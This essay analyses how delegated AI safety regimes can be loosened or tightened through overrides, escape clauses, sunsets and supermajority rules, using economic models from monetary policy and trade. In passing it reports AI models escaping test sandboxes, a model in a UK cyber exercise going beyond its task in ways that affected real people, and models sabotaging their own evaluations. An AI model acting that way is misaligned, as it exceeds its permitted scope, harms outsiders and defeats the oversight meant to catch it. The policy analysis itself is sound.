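# Escape clauses, overrides, sunsets and supermajority rules in delegated AI safety regimes

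## Delegated AI safety rules and the ways to undo them

In a delegated AI safety regime, elected governments give a body outside their daily control the power to set or apply safety rules for artificial intelligence. The body could be a national licensing authority or an agency that several states create by treaty. It would mainly oversee frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its founders must also decide how anyone can undo what it does, since a rule that made sense at the start may stop making sense as the models change.

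In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Wills sketches how a national version might work. The legislature would first prohibit some activity, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Officials would then collect regular reports on safety measures and test results, ask for more information when something worries them, and sit in on internal meetings. Early on, they might only spread good practice among developers. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to the model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Wills points to aviation and nuclear power as fields where governments already supervise companies that know more than they do.

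That argument from expertise would apply equally to officials who answer to a minister. The case for putting them out of the minister's reach is that a government may prefer strict rules when it writes them in advance and lax ones when a decision falls due. For example, a government might agree in January that no developer should release a model that gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. By October, a domestic company has a model that narrowly fails the test, a foreign competitor is about to launch, and an election is three weeks away. The risk is the same, but the harm from refusing is now immediate. Economists call this reversal time inconsistency, and delegated regimes are designed on the assumption that governments are prone to it. A government without this problem would gain nothing by binding itself, because it could keep the decisions to itself and adjust them as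 evidence came in.

Commitment here means how hard it is for a government to abandon a rule it chose earlier, and flexibility means how easily a rule can change when circumstances or evidence change. More of one usually means less of the other, because a minister who wants to drop a rule before an election may be right. New tests may have shown that the danger is smaller than first thought. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the tests or the election prompted the request, and a minister worried about the election has good reason to cite the tests. A regime that refuses all such requests will keep some rules long after they have turned out to be wrong, but granting them all would mean the government had not really delegated any authority.

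### Four devices

An override is a power of the government or legislature to replace the licensing body's decision with its own. A minister who holds one can, for example, license a model that the body has refused. The override cost is whatever a government loses by overriding, such as votes, reputation, market confidence or time, and it keeps overrides from making the regime meaningless. The law can raise this cost by requiring the minister to publish the body's reasons for refusing alongside the minister's reasons for disagreeing, or to wait sixty days while parliament debates. The body is in effect only an adviser if the cost is trivial, and has the final say if it is prohibitive. Formal models of costly overrides make precise the intuition that, at some cost between these extremes, a government should override when it thinks the body has made a serious mistake, but not when it would gain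 only brief good publicity.

An escape clause lets a party lawfully depart from a rule when stated conditions hold or when it pays a stated price, instead of having to win a political fight. For example, several states might agree to cap the computing power any developer may use to train one model. Their agreement could let a state exceed the cap once inspectors confirm that another member already has, or if it pays into a joint fund for safety research. A state that uses the clause has not broken the agreement and remains a member. Someone still has to judge whether the condition holds, and this accounts for much of the difficulty of drafting the clause.

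A treaty can include a relaxation condition, which loosens its limits once specified events occur. For example, a cap might double when independent testers can show that they reliably catch models that sabotage their own evaluations. A treaty can also include a withdrawal clause, which lets one state leave, usually after a notice period.

Under a sunset clause, a rule or power expires on a set date unless somebody renews it. A licensing body's power to refuse models, for example, could lapse after five years unless the legislature votes to renew it. A review clause only requires the rule to be reassessed by a set date, and the rule stays in force meanwhile. If a deadlocked legislature misses the date, the rule lapses under a sunset clause but survives under a review clause. Drafters can also use a sunset to make regulation stricter by attaching it to a permission. If each model's licence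 expires after twelve months, the model comes off the market unless the licence is renewed.

A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority, such as two thirds of the votes, to make or undo a decision. If reversing a licence refusal takes two thirds of a 300-seat chamber, the company's supporters need 200 votes and 101 members can block them. The rule stops any narrow majority, whether its members have panicked about jobs or read the new test results correctly. Its effect also depends on which decisions it covers. A nine-member board that needs six votes to refuse a licence will refuse fewer models than one that needs five.

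### Loosening, tightening and changing the body itself

A minister loosens the regime by licensing a refused model and tightens it by blocking a licensed one. The worry about timing gives a reason to make loosening difficult, but little reason to do the same for tightening. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) give another reason to treat the two differently. They argue that intervention against fast-spreading harms works best early, while information is still incomplete, much as border closures help only before a pandemic has spread. Wrongly delaying a model forgoes some months of benefit, but a wrongly released model may be impossible to recall by the time the harm is clear.

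If safety rules are easy to tighten, a minister could tighten them against a company for reasons unrelated to safety, and governments do impose tighter restrictions. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, reports that government directives had earlier led the AI company Anthropic to pull models from its two most powerful lines, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a later model, records that customers eventually regained access to the suspended Fable 5. The episode was a tightening but not an override, because the executive acted directly, with no independent body in between.

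Overrides also differ in how much they change. When the minister licenses one refused model, the body keeps its powers and can refuse the next. A legislature that strikes biological risks from the body's remit, halves its budget or repeals its statute affects every later decision. If the law makes a single decision very hard to override, a government with a majority may find it easier to rewrite the body's powers, so protecting only individual decisions is a weaker commitment than it seems. The frameworks that Kolt and colleagues compare differ widely in how easily they can be changed. A US executive order of October 2023 imposed binding reporting requirements, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act would be difficult to amend as a whole, although it contains quicker procedures for updating certain provisions.

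A delegated body can also loosen its own rules without any override. Wills counts this discretion among the main attractions of supervision, because officials can begin with informal guidance and escalate only when they learn something that warrants it. Wills admits in the same post that decisions can become arbitrary, that companies may not know how to comply, and that supervisors may grow deferential towards an industry that pays far better than the state. If that deference leads the body's experts to loosen rules without good reason, a minister's power to tighten them is the remedy.

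### How fast the evidence moves

A regime needs more flexibility when the facts its rules are based on change quickly. In AI, those facts change within months, and the changes can justify either stricter or looser rules.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much paid freelance work AI agents can complete unaided. It uses 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. A professional had already finished each one, taking a median of 11.5 hours. An agent succeeds if human evaluators judge that its work is at least as good as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic.

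Most of that rise came at the end, as Fable 5.1, the model's immediate predecessor, scored 17.9%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the developer's account of its safety tests, is dated 1 September. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) came out ten weeks later, on 9 November. A regulator that held its yearly review in early September would have used scores at most about half as high as November's, and would not have looked again until September 2027. Such jumps may also become more frequent. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimates that AI already speeds up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

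The index covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork and excludes projects that require interaction with people. It measures usefulness, but a safety body would care more about dangerous skills, which have also risen. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with looser safeguards for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already published. Anthropic gives a figure of 78.3% for Mythos 5.1.

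Evidence about how models behave has been mixed. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 had fewer escapes in controlled tests from its sandbox, a closed test environment that should keep a model away from outside systems (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Taken alone, this result supports relaxing any limits a regulator imposed because earlier models escaped.

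On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published a report on a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model in the same line, had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, its standard practice at the time, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. After several disclosures about behaviour in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". The rating was still "low" in November despite the better sandbox results, and Mowshowitz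 tentatively agreed with it.

A single release can give reasons to loosen some rules and tighten others. In September Anthropic kept a wide safety margin on the automatic filters that block risky requests to Fable 5.1, knowing that they would also stop some harmless ones. Pogorelec writes that Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks in early testing and that the company considers its safeguards just as robust. A statute that had fixed September's filter settings and list of approved users would have kept obstructing legitimate work while giving those users a model considerably better at finding exploitable bugs.

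An escape clause or relaxation condition needs to name the evidence that triggers it. That evidence can be hard to specify, as with the CB-2 threshold in Anthropic's policy, which covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Before releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had expert teams use it on demanding research tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5, though no report scored above three out of ten for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what number would have led to the opposite conclusion and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance.

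Kolt and colleagues found the same gap in public rules. The American, Chinese and European frameworks they examined can all be changed, but none specifies what information should trigger a change. They do not think this is necessarily a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency also have limits. But an open standard leaves the judgement to whoever holds the power at the time, and the problem of timing returns if that person is a minister facing an election.

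### Evidence from other fields

No country appears to have a frontier AI regulator that is independent of its government and subject to a formal power of override. The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, is the EU's executive. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government, and it tests models but does not license them. Most evidence on how overrides, escape clauses, sunsets and supermajorities work in practice therefore comes from other fields, such as monetary policy and trade. Those fields differ from AI in how much data is available. Critics of a central bank can check its decisions against decades of inflation figures, whereas the Remote Labor Index, which measures how well AI can do remote work, did not exist before October 2025.

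## Models in which the government can override at a cost

Economists worked out the logic of a costly override for central banks, where the temptation to abandon a rule is easy to write down. A government would like output and employment to be higher than the economy sustains by itself. Unexpected inflation can raise both for a while, because employers and workers have already agreed wages and higher prices make labour cheaper. Costa (2021), in *Time Inconsistency in Monetary Policy*, gives a textbook version in which society's loss in any year is

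L = π² + φ(y − y*)²

Here π is inflation, y is output, y* is the output society would like, and φ is the weight society puts on output. Output equals its natural level, plus a multiple of unexpected inflation, plus a random shock. People form their expectations and sign wage contracts before the shock arrives. The policymaker sees the shock before choosing inflation.

Suppose that desired output is 2 points above the natural level, that each point of surprise inflation adds one point of output, and that φ is 1. If people expected no inflation, the government would create 1% inflation in a year without shocks, because the extra output would be worth it. People know this, so they expect more. Their expectations settle at 2%, where the government no longer gains from surprising them. The economy then has 2% inflation with no extra output, and economists call this 2% the inflation bias. However,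 the government's freedom to create surprise inflation helps in a bad year. If a shock would cut output by 4 points, the government raises inflation to 4% and output falls by only 2 points.

### A banker stricter than society

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In the example above, a banker who puts three times society's weight on inflation has less to gain from surprise inflation, so people expect inflation of only two thirds of a percent. But this banker also responds less to shocks, and lets output fall by 3 points instead of 2 after the shock of −4.

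Rogoff found that the ideal banker puts a large but finite extra weight on inflation. A banker who shares society's preferences already responds correctly to shocks, so making the banker slightly stricter does almost no harm and noticeably reduces the inflation bias. If the banker is already extremely strict, there is hardly any bias left to remove, and more strictness mainly makes output less stable. The ideal strictness depends on the size of the shocks. In the example, the ideal banker weights inflation about 3.2 times as heavily as society does if the variance of the shocks is 4, and about 1.9 times as heavily if it is 16.

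*Optimal Commitment in an Open Economy* (Eijffinger and Schaling, 1995) derives the same pattern more generally. The best degree of central bank independence falls as shocks grow and rises as surprise inflation becomes more tempting. There is little evidence that countries follow this advice. *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness* (Eijffinger and Hoeberichts, 1998) tests four such influences on 19 industrial countries, and only the benefit of surprise inflation is statistically significant.

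Eijffinger and Hoeberichts also separate the banker's strictness from the banker's independence. They treat policy as an average of the banker's aims and society's, with independence as the weight on the banker's. Only the product of independence and extra strictness then matters, so a government can make up for weak legal protection by appointing stricter people. This averaging dilutes the banker's influence equally in calm years and in crises, whereas a government that can override only at a cost leaves the banker alone in calm years.

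### The threat of an override

Susanne Lohmann published the standard model of this arrangement in 1992. It keeps Rogoff's strict banker and gives the government a final move:

1. The government appoints a banker who is stricter than society and fixes the cost of an override.
2. People form their expectations of inflation.
3. A shock arrives, and both the banker and the government see it.
4. The banker chooses a rate of inflation.
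5. The government accepts it, or pays the cost and sets its own rate.

The banker's loss function is the same as society's but puts more weight on inflation. The government's is society's loss, plus the override cost if it overrides. One solves the model backwards from the last step, the government's decision whether to override. Because losses grow with the square of a mistake, a small gap between the banker's choice and the government's own adds little to the government's loss, but a large gap adds a lot. *Political Pressures and Monetary Mystique* (Geraats 2005) analyses a similar model in which the banker's inflation target varies instead of the shock. The government there accepts any gap up to √(2C), where C is the override cost.

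The banker knows this limit and would rather compromise on the rate than be overridden. The banker therefore sets their preferred rate if it lies within the limit, and otherwise sets the rate at the limit, where the government is indifferent between accepting and overriding. The government never overrides, but the threat changes policy when the banker's preferred rate lies outside the limit.

The table continues the example. Shocks of −4, 0 and +4 are equally likely, the banker puts triple weight on inflation, and the government tolerates a gap of one point. The three resulting rates average 1%, which is what people expect.

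| Shock to output | Government's preferred inflation | Banker's preferred inflation | Resulting inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 3.5% | 1.75% | 2.5% |
| 0 | 1.5% | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| +4 | −0.5% | −0.25% | −0.25% |

The banker yields to the government only in the slump, and society's average loss is 10.9. If overrides cost nothing, the government effectively sets inflation every year and the loss is 13.3. If overrides are impossible, the loss with the same banker is 11.1.

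An intermediate cost does better for reasons that do not depend on these numbers. If overrides are free and the founders add a small cost, the banker can hold inflation slightly below the government's wish every year. This reduces the bias, and policy still responds almost fully to shocks. If overrides are impossible and the founders instead allow them at a very high cost, the threat of an override affects policy only in the most extreme years, when a stronger response is worth most. Those years are too rare to raise expected inflation by much. Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, report Lohmann's general result that a government that can choose both the banker's preferences and the override cost does better than it would with an independent banker, whether that banker shares society's preferences or is stricter.

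New Zealand and the United Kingdom have given their governments override powers of this kind. In Lohmann's model, such a power may be working as intended even if nobody has ever used it, so the number of overrides is a poor measure of a government's influence.

### A simple rule with a costly exception

Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, gave a different reason for allowing an override but attaching a penalty to it. They doubted that anyone could write a rule for events such as wars, market panics or "horizon-expanding inventions", because there is too little experience of them to assign probabilities. They argued that officials should follow a simple rule that outsiders can verify they are following, and depart from it only after large and poorly understood shocks. A penalty for departing, large enough but not too large, would keep officials to the rule the rest of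 the time.

In this model, the rule reduces the inflation bias even in years when officials override it. Under full discretion, the bias is d/a, where d is the gap that tempts the government to inflate and a is the weight on inflation. If officials follow the rule a fraction q of the time, the bias in the override years is d/(a + q), because wage-setters cannot be sure an exception is coming. With d and a both equal to 1 and q equal to 0.8, the bias drops from 1 to 0.56 in the override years and to 0.11 on average over all years.

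Officials should depart from the rule more often when shocks can be larger. If a is 1 and all shocks up to some maximum are equally likely, they should follow the rule 80% of the time when the maximum is about 1.4 times d, and 40% of the time when it is about 3.6 times d. If the maximum is smaller than d, they should never depart from the rule. Unlike Rogoff, Flood and Isard want officials whose preferences resemble society's, because the rule and the penalty supply the commitment. A safety regime built on their plan would have a fixed numerical limit and would not need unusually cautious people to apply it.

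### An illustration with safety rules

The same reasoning applies to a body that sets safety rules. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that higher numbers mean stricter rules and that θ measures how reassuring the evidence is, with negative values for alarming evidence. The ideal strictness is 10 − θ. The government reads the evidence correctly but always wants rules two points laxer than the ideal, so it aims for 8 − θ. The body's officials want 10 whatever the evidence. The government overrides their decision if it differs from what the government wants by more than k, so the officials concede just enough to prevent an override.

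| Evidence | Ideal | Government wants | Result if k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 5 (reassuring) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| θ = 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| θ = −5 (alarming) | 15 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 |

With k = 2, the result is 10 − θ, the ideal, for every θ of zero or more. The officials' rigidity leads to stricter rules and the government's threat to override leads to laxer ones, and a tolerated gap of two points exactly cancels the government's bias. A higher cost preserves too much of the officials' rigidity. With k = 4 and θ = 5, for example, the result is 7 and the ideal is 5. If the cost is lower, some of the government's bias remains, so with k = 1 and θ = 0 the result is 9 instead of the ideal 10.

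Alarming evidence changes the effect of the override cost, which now helps the officials avoid tightening the rules. At θ = −5 the ideal is 15 and even the biased government wants 13, but the officials still want 10. With k = 2 they concede only one point and the result is 11, whereas a free override would give 13. Weaker warnings have no effect on the rules when k = 2, which stay at 10 as θ falls from 0 to −4 and the ideal rises from 10 to 14.

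Tightening may therefore deserve a lower override cost than loosening. If the government can tighten at no cost but can loosen only when the gap exceeds two points, the result is ideal for all reassuring evidence and never more than two points too lax for alarming evidence. Monetary economics has a precedent for setting different costs for the two directions. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld 1991) models a government that faces one political cost for devaluing its currency and another for revaluing it. The best thresholds for the two moves differ even if good and bad shocks are equally likely, because the government is tempted in only one direction.

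This conclusion holds only if the government's errors are always towards laxity. Suppose instead that it wants 12 − θ, because it is panicking after an accident or wants to punish a particular company. If it can tighten the rules at no cost, then at θ = 0 it sets them at 12 when 10 would be right. A cost of k = 2 would have kept them at 10.

The conclusion also assumes that the officials are slow to react to danger. If they followed the evidence and wanted 10 − θ, they would tighten to 15 unprompted, and any k of two or more would give the ideal result throughout, so making it easy for the government to tighten would add nothing. Another assumption is that the law can tell tightening from loosening, but a change that moves testing effort from biological risks to cyber risks does some of each. If a government raises strictness to 15 in an emergency, the return to 10 has to be easy, or every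 false alarm will leave the rules permanently tighter.

Finally, the example assumes that a point of excess strictness does as much harm as a point of excess laxity. If a dangerous release is harder to reverse than a delayed one, the case for making tightening easy is stronger than it is in the example.

### Setting the cost and keeping it there

Mihov and Sibert call it implausible that a government could precisely choose both the banker's preferences and the cost of overriding. Flood and Isard concede that experiment may be the only way to find out how severe the penalty should be. Geraats's formula is somewhat reassuring, because the tolerated gap grows only with the square root of the cost. In the safety example, a cost of 2 gives the right gap of two points, a cost of 8 gives a gap of four, and a cost of 0.5 gives a gap of one. If founders set the cost four times too high, the rules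 would be at most two points too strict when the evidence is reassuring. With no override, rigid officials would be five points too strict at θ = 5.

The effect of an override cost also depends on who bears it. Obstfeld points out that a cost borne by society as a whole cannot by itself align a policymaker's choices with society's interests, because the policymaker must lose something that society does not. A cut in the policymaker's salary, with the money going to the government budget, would impose such a loss. Delaying every licence for sixty days might not, since companies and their customers would bear much of the loss.

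Drift is a harder problem, because most of the penalty comes from outside the statute. A government that can create an institution by decree can usually abolish it by decree. *Why Do Institutions Matter* (Lohmann 2003) argues that the restraint comes from an audience that can notice a breach and punish it, such as voters, wage-setters, investors or other governments. Dismissing a central banker makes the front page, but usually only specialists notice a missed money-supply target, since few voters know the target exists. Voters can impose the heaviest penalty, but millions of people cannot coordinate on a detailed list of acceptable excuses. Specialists are better at recognising a justified departure but have less power to punish an unjustified one.

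The cost of overriding an AI regulator would therefore vary from case to case. A minister who licensed a refused model might face a public row, or gain votes if the model were popular. A minister who lowered the pass mark on a technical test might lose nothing, because few people would notice. Unlike the length of a waiting period, the number of voters who care is not something the law can fix. Voters may also care least when an election makes loosening the rules most attractive.

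In Geraats's model, officials also have a source of protection that no law creates, because they see economic disturbances that the government cannot observe. The government does not know whether their decision reflects stricter preferences or a real disturbance, so it may choose badly if it overrides them. It therefore hesitates even when an override has no direct cost. Geraats gives the example of the US Federal Reserve, which became more opaque about policy under Paul Volcker in October 1979, and argues that this helped to keep Congress from interfering during a painful fight against inflation.

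Openness can thus make overrides easier or harder. In Geraats's model, publishing more of the data that officials use narrows their freedom, while openness about their aims widens it. Requiring a safety body to publish all its test results might make overrides easier, while requiring the minister to publish reasons for disagreeing makes them more embarrassing. Geraats recommends securing independence before insisting on open data. But keeping a safety body's data secret until then would also hide the mistakes of officials who had stopped responding to evidence.

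### When nobody knows the government's bias

The officials in the illustration know exactly how far they must concede. Suppose instead that they believe the government wants rules two points too lax, when it wants them four points too lax. At θ = 5 they set strictness at 5, expecting the government to want 3 and to accept a gap of two. The government actually wants 1, so the gap is four, and it overrides them and sets 1. Had they known, they would have set 3 and kept control. Geraats notes that overrides can occur in the model once the government's preferences are uncertain. An override may follow from a misjudgement about how much the government would tolerate, as well as from disagreement over the evidence.

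Founders face the same uncertainty when they set k, because the right k equals the government's bias. Mihov and Sibert add that nobody can define in advance which circumstances should trigger intervention. British law allows the Treasury to instruct the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances", and an opportunistic government could claim that such circumstances exist when they do not. A government that must enforce a commitment on its central bank may also be tempted not to enforce it, which moves the original problem to enforcement without solving it.

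Their alternative is to drop the override and rely on a committee, modeled as two members serving overlapping two-period terms. Hawks always vote for zero inflation. Doves share society's preferences, and nobody outside can tell a new dove from a hawk. If the two members vote differently, the committee sets about 29% of the inflation a dove would choose. New doves often vote like hawks when shocks are small, because a reputation for toughness keeps expected inflation low and makes a later surprise more effective. When a shock is large enough, responding to it is worth more to them than the reputation. The committee therefore tends to be strict in ordinary times and flexible in extreme ones, much as in Lohmann's model, but without any government intervention.

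Mihov and Sibert test this with numerical solutions. Where a zero-inflation rule and full discretion do equally badly, the committee beats both for every mix of hawks and doves. With smaller shocks, it needs a minimum share of hawks to beat the rule. But a committee of two hawks will not respond to a shock of any size, and nobody outside it can force it to. A safety regime without an override would run the same risk if its whole board ignored new evidence for tightening or loosening the rules.

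### When people expect an override

Obstfeld's objection applies even if the founders have found the right cost. In that model, a government fixes its exchange rate but can devalue at a political cost. Workers agree wages before the government decides. If they expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages to protect themselves from the resulting inflation. The higher wages cause unemployment unless the government devalues, so it fulfills the workers' expectation by devaluing after shocks that would not otherwise have made it do so. With the same political cost, the economy can settle where people expect few devaluations or where they expect many.

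Obstfeld measures each outcome by how much larger the economy's shocks would have to be for an ideally committed government to do equally badly. In one numerical example, the same political cost is consistent with three outcomes. In the best, the government devalues about 13% of the time and the outcome scores 87%, compared with 100% for a permanently fixed rate with no escape clause. The other two score 240% and 329%, the latter barely better than the 336% for no commitment at all. The damage occurs even without a devaluation, because wages and unemployment stay too high while the rate holds, which Obstfeld thought probably described Italy in the late 1980s.

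The danger depends on the strength of the temptation. When Obstfeld halves the gap that tempts the government and makes the government less willing to accommodate people's expectations, only one outcome remains, and the right cost produces it. But a real government may not be in this position. If it isn't, Obstfeld suggests that a prohibitive cost may be safer. A penalty that varied with circumstances might also help, but designing it would take more knowledge of the economy than anyone has.

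An AI regime could face a similar loop if private companies' early decisions make a rule more damaging to keep later. Suppose developers expect the government to relax a cap on computing power, and they borrow to build data centres that are worth building only if it does. Keeping the cap would then leave the sites idle and threaten jobs and loans. In the earlier illustration, this might raise the government's bias from two points to four. With k = 2 and θ = 5, the officials would then have to concede down to 3 instead of 5. The developers' expectation of a laxer rule would have come true only because they had invested on the strength of it.

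Making rules easy to tighten could create its own feedback loop. Companies that expect stricter rules next month have a reason to release models this month, before they have finished testing them, and that rush may justify the stricter rules. This is an argument for letting emergency restrictions take effect at once, without the waiting period that would suit a decision to loosen the rules.

### Commitment as an investment

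Most of these models assume that founders choose a regime once. In *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, Haubrich and Ritter (1995) instead let a government commit now or wait until it knows more, much as a company can delay building a factory. Adopting a rule gives up some freedom to respond, while a government that keeps its discretion this year can still adopt a rule next year. The ability to wait therefore has its own value, which economists call option value.

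In Haubrich and Ritter's numerical example, permanent commitment to a simple rule beats permanent discretion whatever the current shock. Yet a government that can wait declines to commit about 30% of the time, because after a large shock it prefers to respond now and adopt the rule later. Raising the variance of the shocks by a tenth increases that share to about 35%. By the same logic, governments that can break a commitment at a cost are slow to leave a rule they already have. Two governments in identical circumstances can then have different regimes because their histories differ.

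This gives governments a defensible reason to delay creating a strong AI regulator while the evidence is changing quickly. But the value of waiting depends on still being able to commit later. In the first version of the model, a year's delay causes only that year's losses, and next year's choice is just as good. If companies can release AI systems that nobody can recall, or grow influential enough to block a regulator, delay removes some of the later options. The option argument then favours acting sooner, because a temporary limit on releases preserves choices that a release would remove.

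In *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) model a government that chooses how costly it will be to break its promise. Some governments bear this cost and others do not, and the public cannot tell them apart. A strong commitment is more attractive if the public already thinks the government dependable, because the promise then changes expectations more. It is less attractive if the range of possible shocks is wide, because the government is more likely to break the promise and bear the cost.

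Cukierman and colleagues use this to explain why Latin American countries with high inflation had not replaced their currencies with the dollar. Their governments feared that a severe shock would force them to reverse the decision at great cost. They argue that governments would make such strong commitments only once they had a good chance of keeping them, and that by then the commitments might no longer be needed. If the same holds for AI, governments will be most willing to make a regulator hard to override when the evidence has settled and the pressure to release new models has eased.

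## Models in which an escape must be paid for or proved

In Lohmann's model, a government can overrule its central banker whenever it is willing to accept the resulting loss. States that sign a treaty cannot overrule one another, and usually no court can make them comply. Yet any of them may face a year when keeping the agreement is politically unbearable. Escape clauses are meant for such years, and economists have modelled some that require a payment and others that require proof.

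### A price agreed in advance

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two countries that have agreed to keep tariffs low. Each year, either country would gain by raising its own tariffs while the other kept to the agreement, but both lose if both raise them. The political influence of each country's domestic firms also changes unpredictably from year to year, and only that country's government observes the change. The gain from a breach is therefore small in most years and occasionally very large.

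Without an escape clause, any breach ends cooperation for good. This threat prevents breaches only if each government values future cooperation more than the largest gain it could make from a breach. Otherwise, one government will eventually have a year when a breach is worth more to it than future cooperation, and its breach will end an agreement that both governments wanted to keep.

An escape clause lets a government raise its tariffs for one year if it pays a price, then return to cooperation the next year with its reputation intact. The two governments bargain over the price at the start, when neither knows which of them will need the clause.

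The same logic would apply to states that cap the computing power developers may use to train one model. Suppose that a government gains 1 by exceeding the cap in an ordinary year, 5 in a hard year and 20 in a crisis, and that future cooperation is worth 10 to it. (In the full model this last value depends on the price, but the example holds it fixed.)

| Price of escape | Ordinary year (gain 1) | Hard year (gain 5) | Crisis (gain 20) |
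|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| 3 | Complies | Escapes | Escapes |
| 8 | Complies | Complies | Escapes |
| 12 | Complies | Complies | Leaves for good |

At a price of 0.5, the cap has no practical effect. At 12, a government in a crisis would get 18 by paying and staying in the agreement (20 − 12 + 10) but 20 by leaving, so the agreement collapses. The agreement survives at a price of either 3 or 8, and which is better depends on the harm to other states. If each breach harms other states by 6, 8 is better because it deters a wasteful breach worth 5 but allows a justified one worth 20. Rosendorff and Milner compare this to the legal theory of efficient breach, under which the law should let a party break a contract and pay damages when that is better overall than performing it.

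A government pays without being forced because the price is lower than the value of the cooperation it would otherwise lose. The others tolerate the breach because they may need the clause themselves. The treaty's institution only has to check that the government has paid and tell the other members, so the payment must be visible. If the price is low enough, the arrangement can work even among governments that care little about the future, whereas without the clause only patient governments can sustain cooperation.

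The right penalty for using an escape clause also depends on how easily states can avoid their obligations in other ways. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a country that used the escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or face retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used antidumping rules, which allow duties on imports sold at unfairly low prices and require no compensation, more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards. If the penalty for using an AI escape clause were too heavy, a state might instead split one large training run into two that each fit under the cap.

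Escape clauses can also make states more willing to sign, because a bad bargain binds them less tightly. Rosendorff and Milner observe that arms control treaties rarely allow temporary escapes, and suggest that leaders face fewer domestic surprises in arms control than in trade. An AI treaty would have military stakes, but it would also restrict large companies that lobby their governments, so the trade model may fit it better. The model assumes two identical countries, but a government that companies can easily sway would want a lower price for escape than one that can resist them. Rosendorff and Milner leave open how such governments would agree on a price.

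### Why a free escape clause fails

Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, show that an escape clause achieves no more than a single well-chosen maximum tariff if governments can use it without giving anything up. In their model, governments agree on one maximum for normal times and a higher one for times of exceptional political pressure, but each government alone knows how much pressure it faces. Any government that wants to exceed the lower maximum will therefore claim exceptional pressure, so only the higher one has any effect. If other governments could observe the pressure, two maximums could do better than one.

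One remedy is to require a government that invokes the clause to set its tariff at exactly the higher level, which hurts it if it did not need a tariff that high. This would be perverse for AI, because to prove its need was genuine, a state would have to train a larger model than it wanted. Another remedy is a payment to the trading partner that rises with the tariff. If governments value the future enough, this produces the best tariff for the two countries together at every level of pressure. An AI treaty could likewise charge for each unit of computing power above the cap.

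A waiting period before the clause can be used again also penalizes its use. Under WTO rules, a country that uses the clause to protect an industry for some number of years must wait the same number of years before doing so again. The WTO also waived compensation for the first three years of use. Rosendorff and Milner see that waiver as a sensible reduction in the penalty, one that would draw governments back to the clause from antidumping duties. Bagwell and Staiger urge caution because compensation may deter governments from making false claims. For AI, a waiting period would deter casual use, but it would have little effect if a single release gave the state everything it wanted.

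Bagwell and Staiger's payment moves money from one government to another, so the two together lose nothing. Many other penalties hurt everyone. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) studies such penalties for breaking limits on government deficits, where a breach may raise the country's borrowing costs or force budget cuts. It also assumes that society can impose penalties only up to some maximum. Under the paper's assumptions, the best rule is a single limit with the harshest available penalty for any breach, because milder penalties do harm without deterring enough. A government should still break the limit and take the penalty after extreme shocks, but only if the available penalties are weak and such shocks are fairly rare. An AI treaty could therefore charge a sliding fee if the money went to the other members, but would have less reason to use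 graded trade sanctions that hurt both sides.

### A limit with a right to be checked

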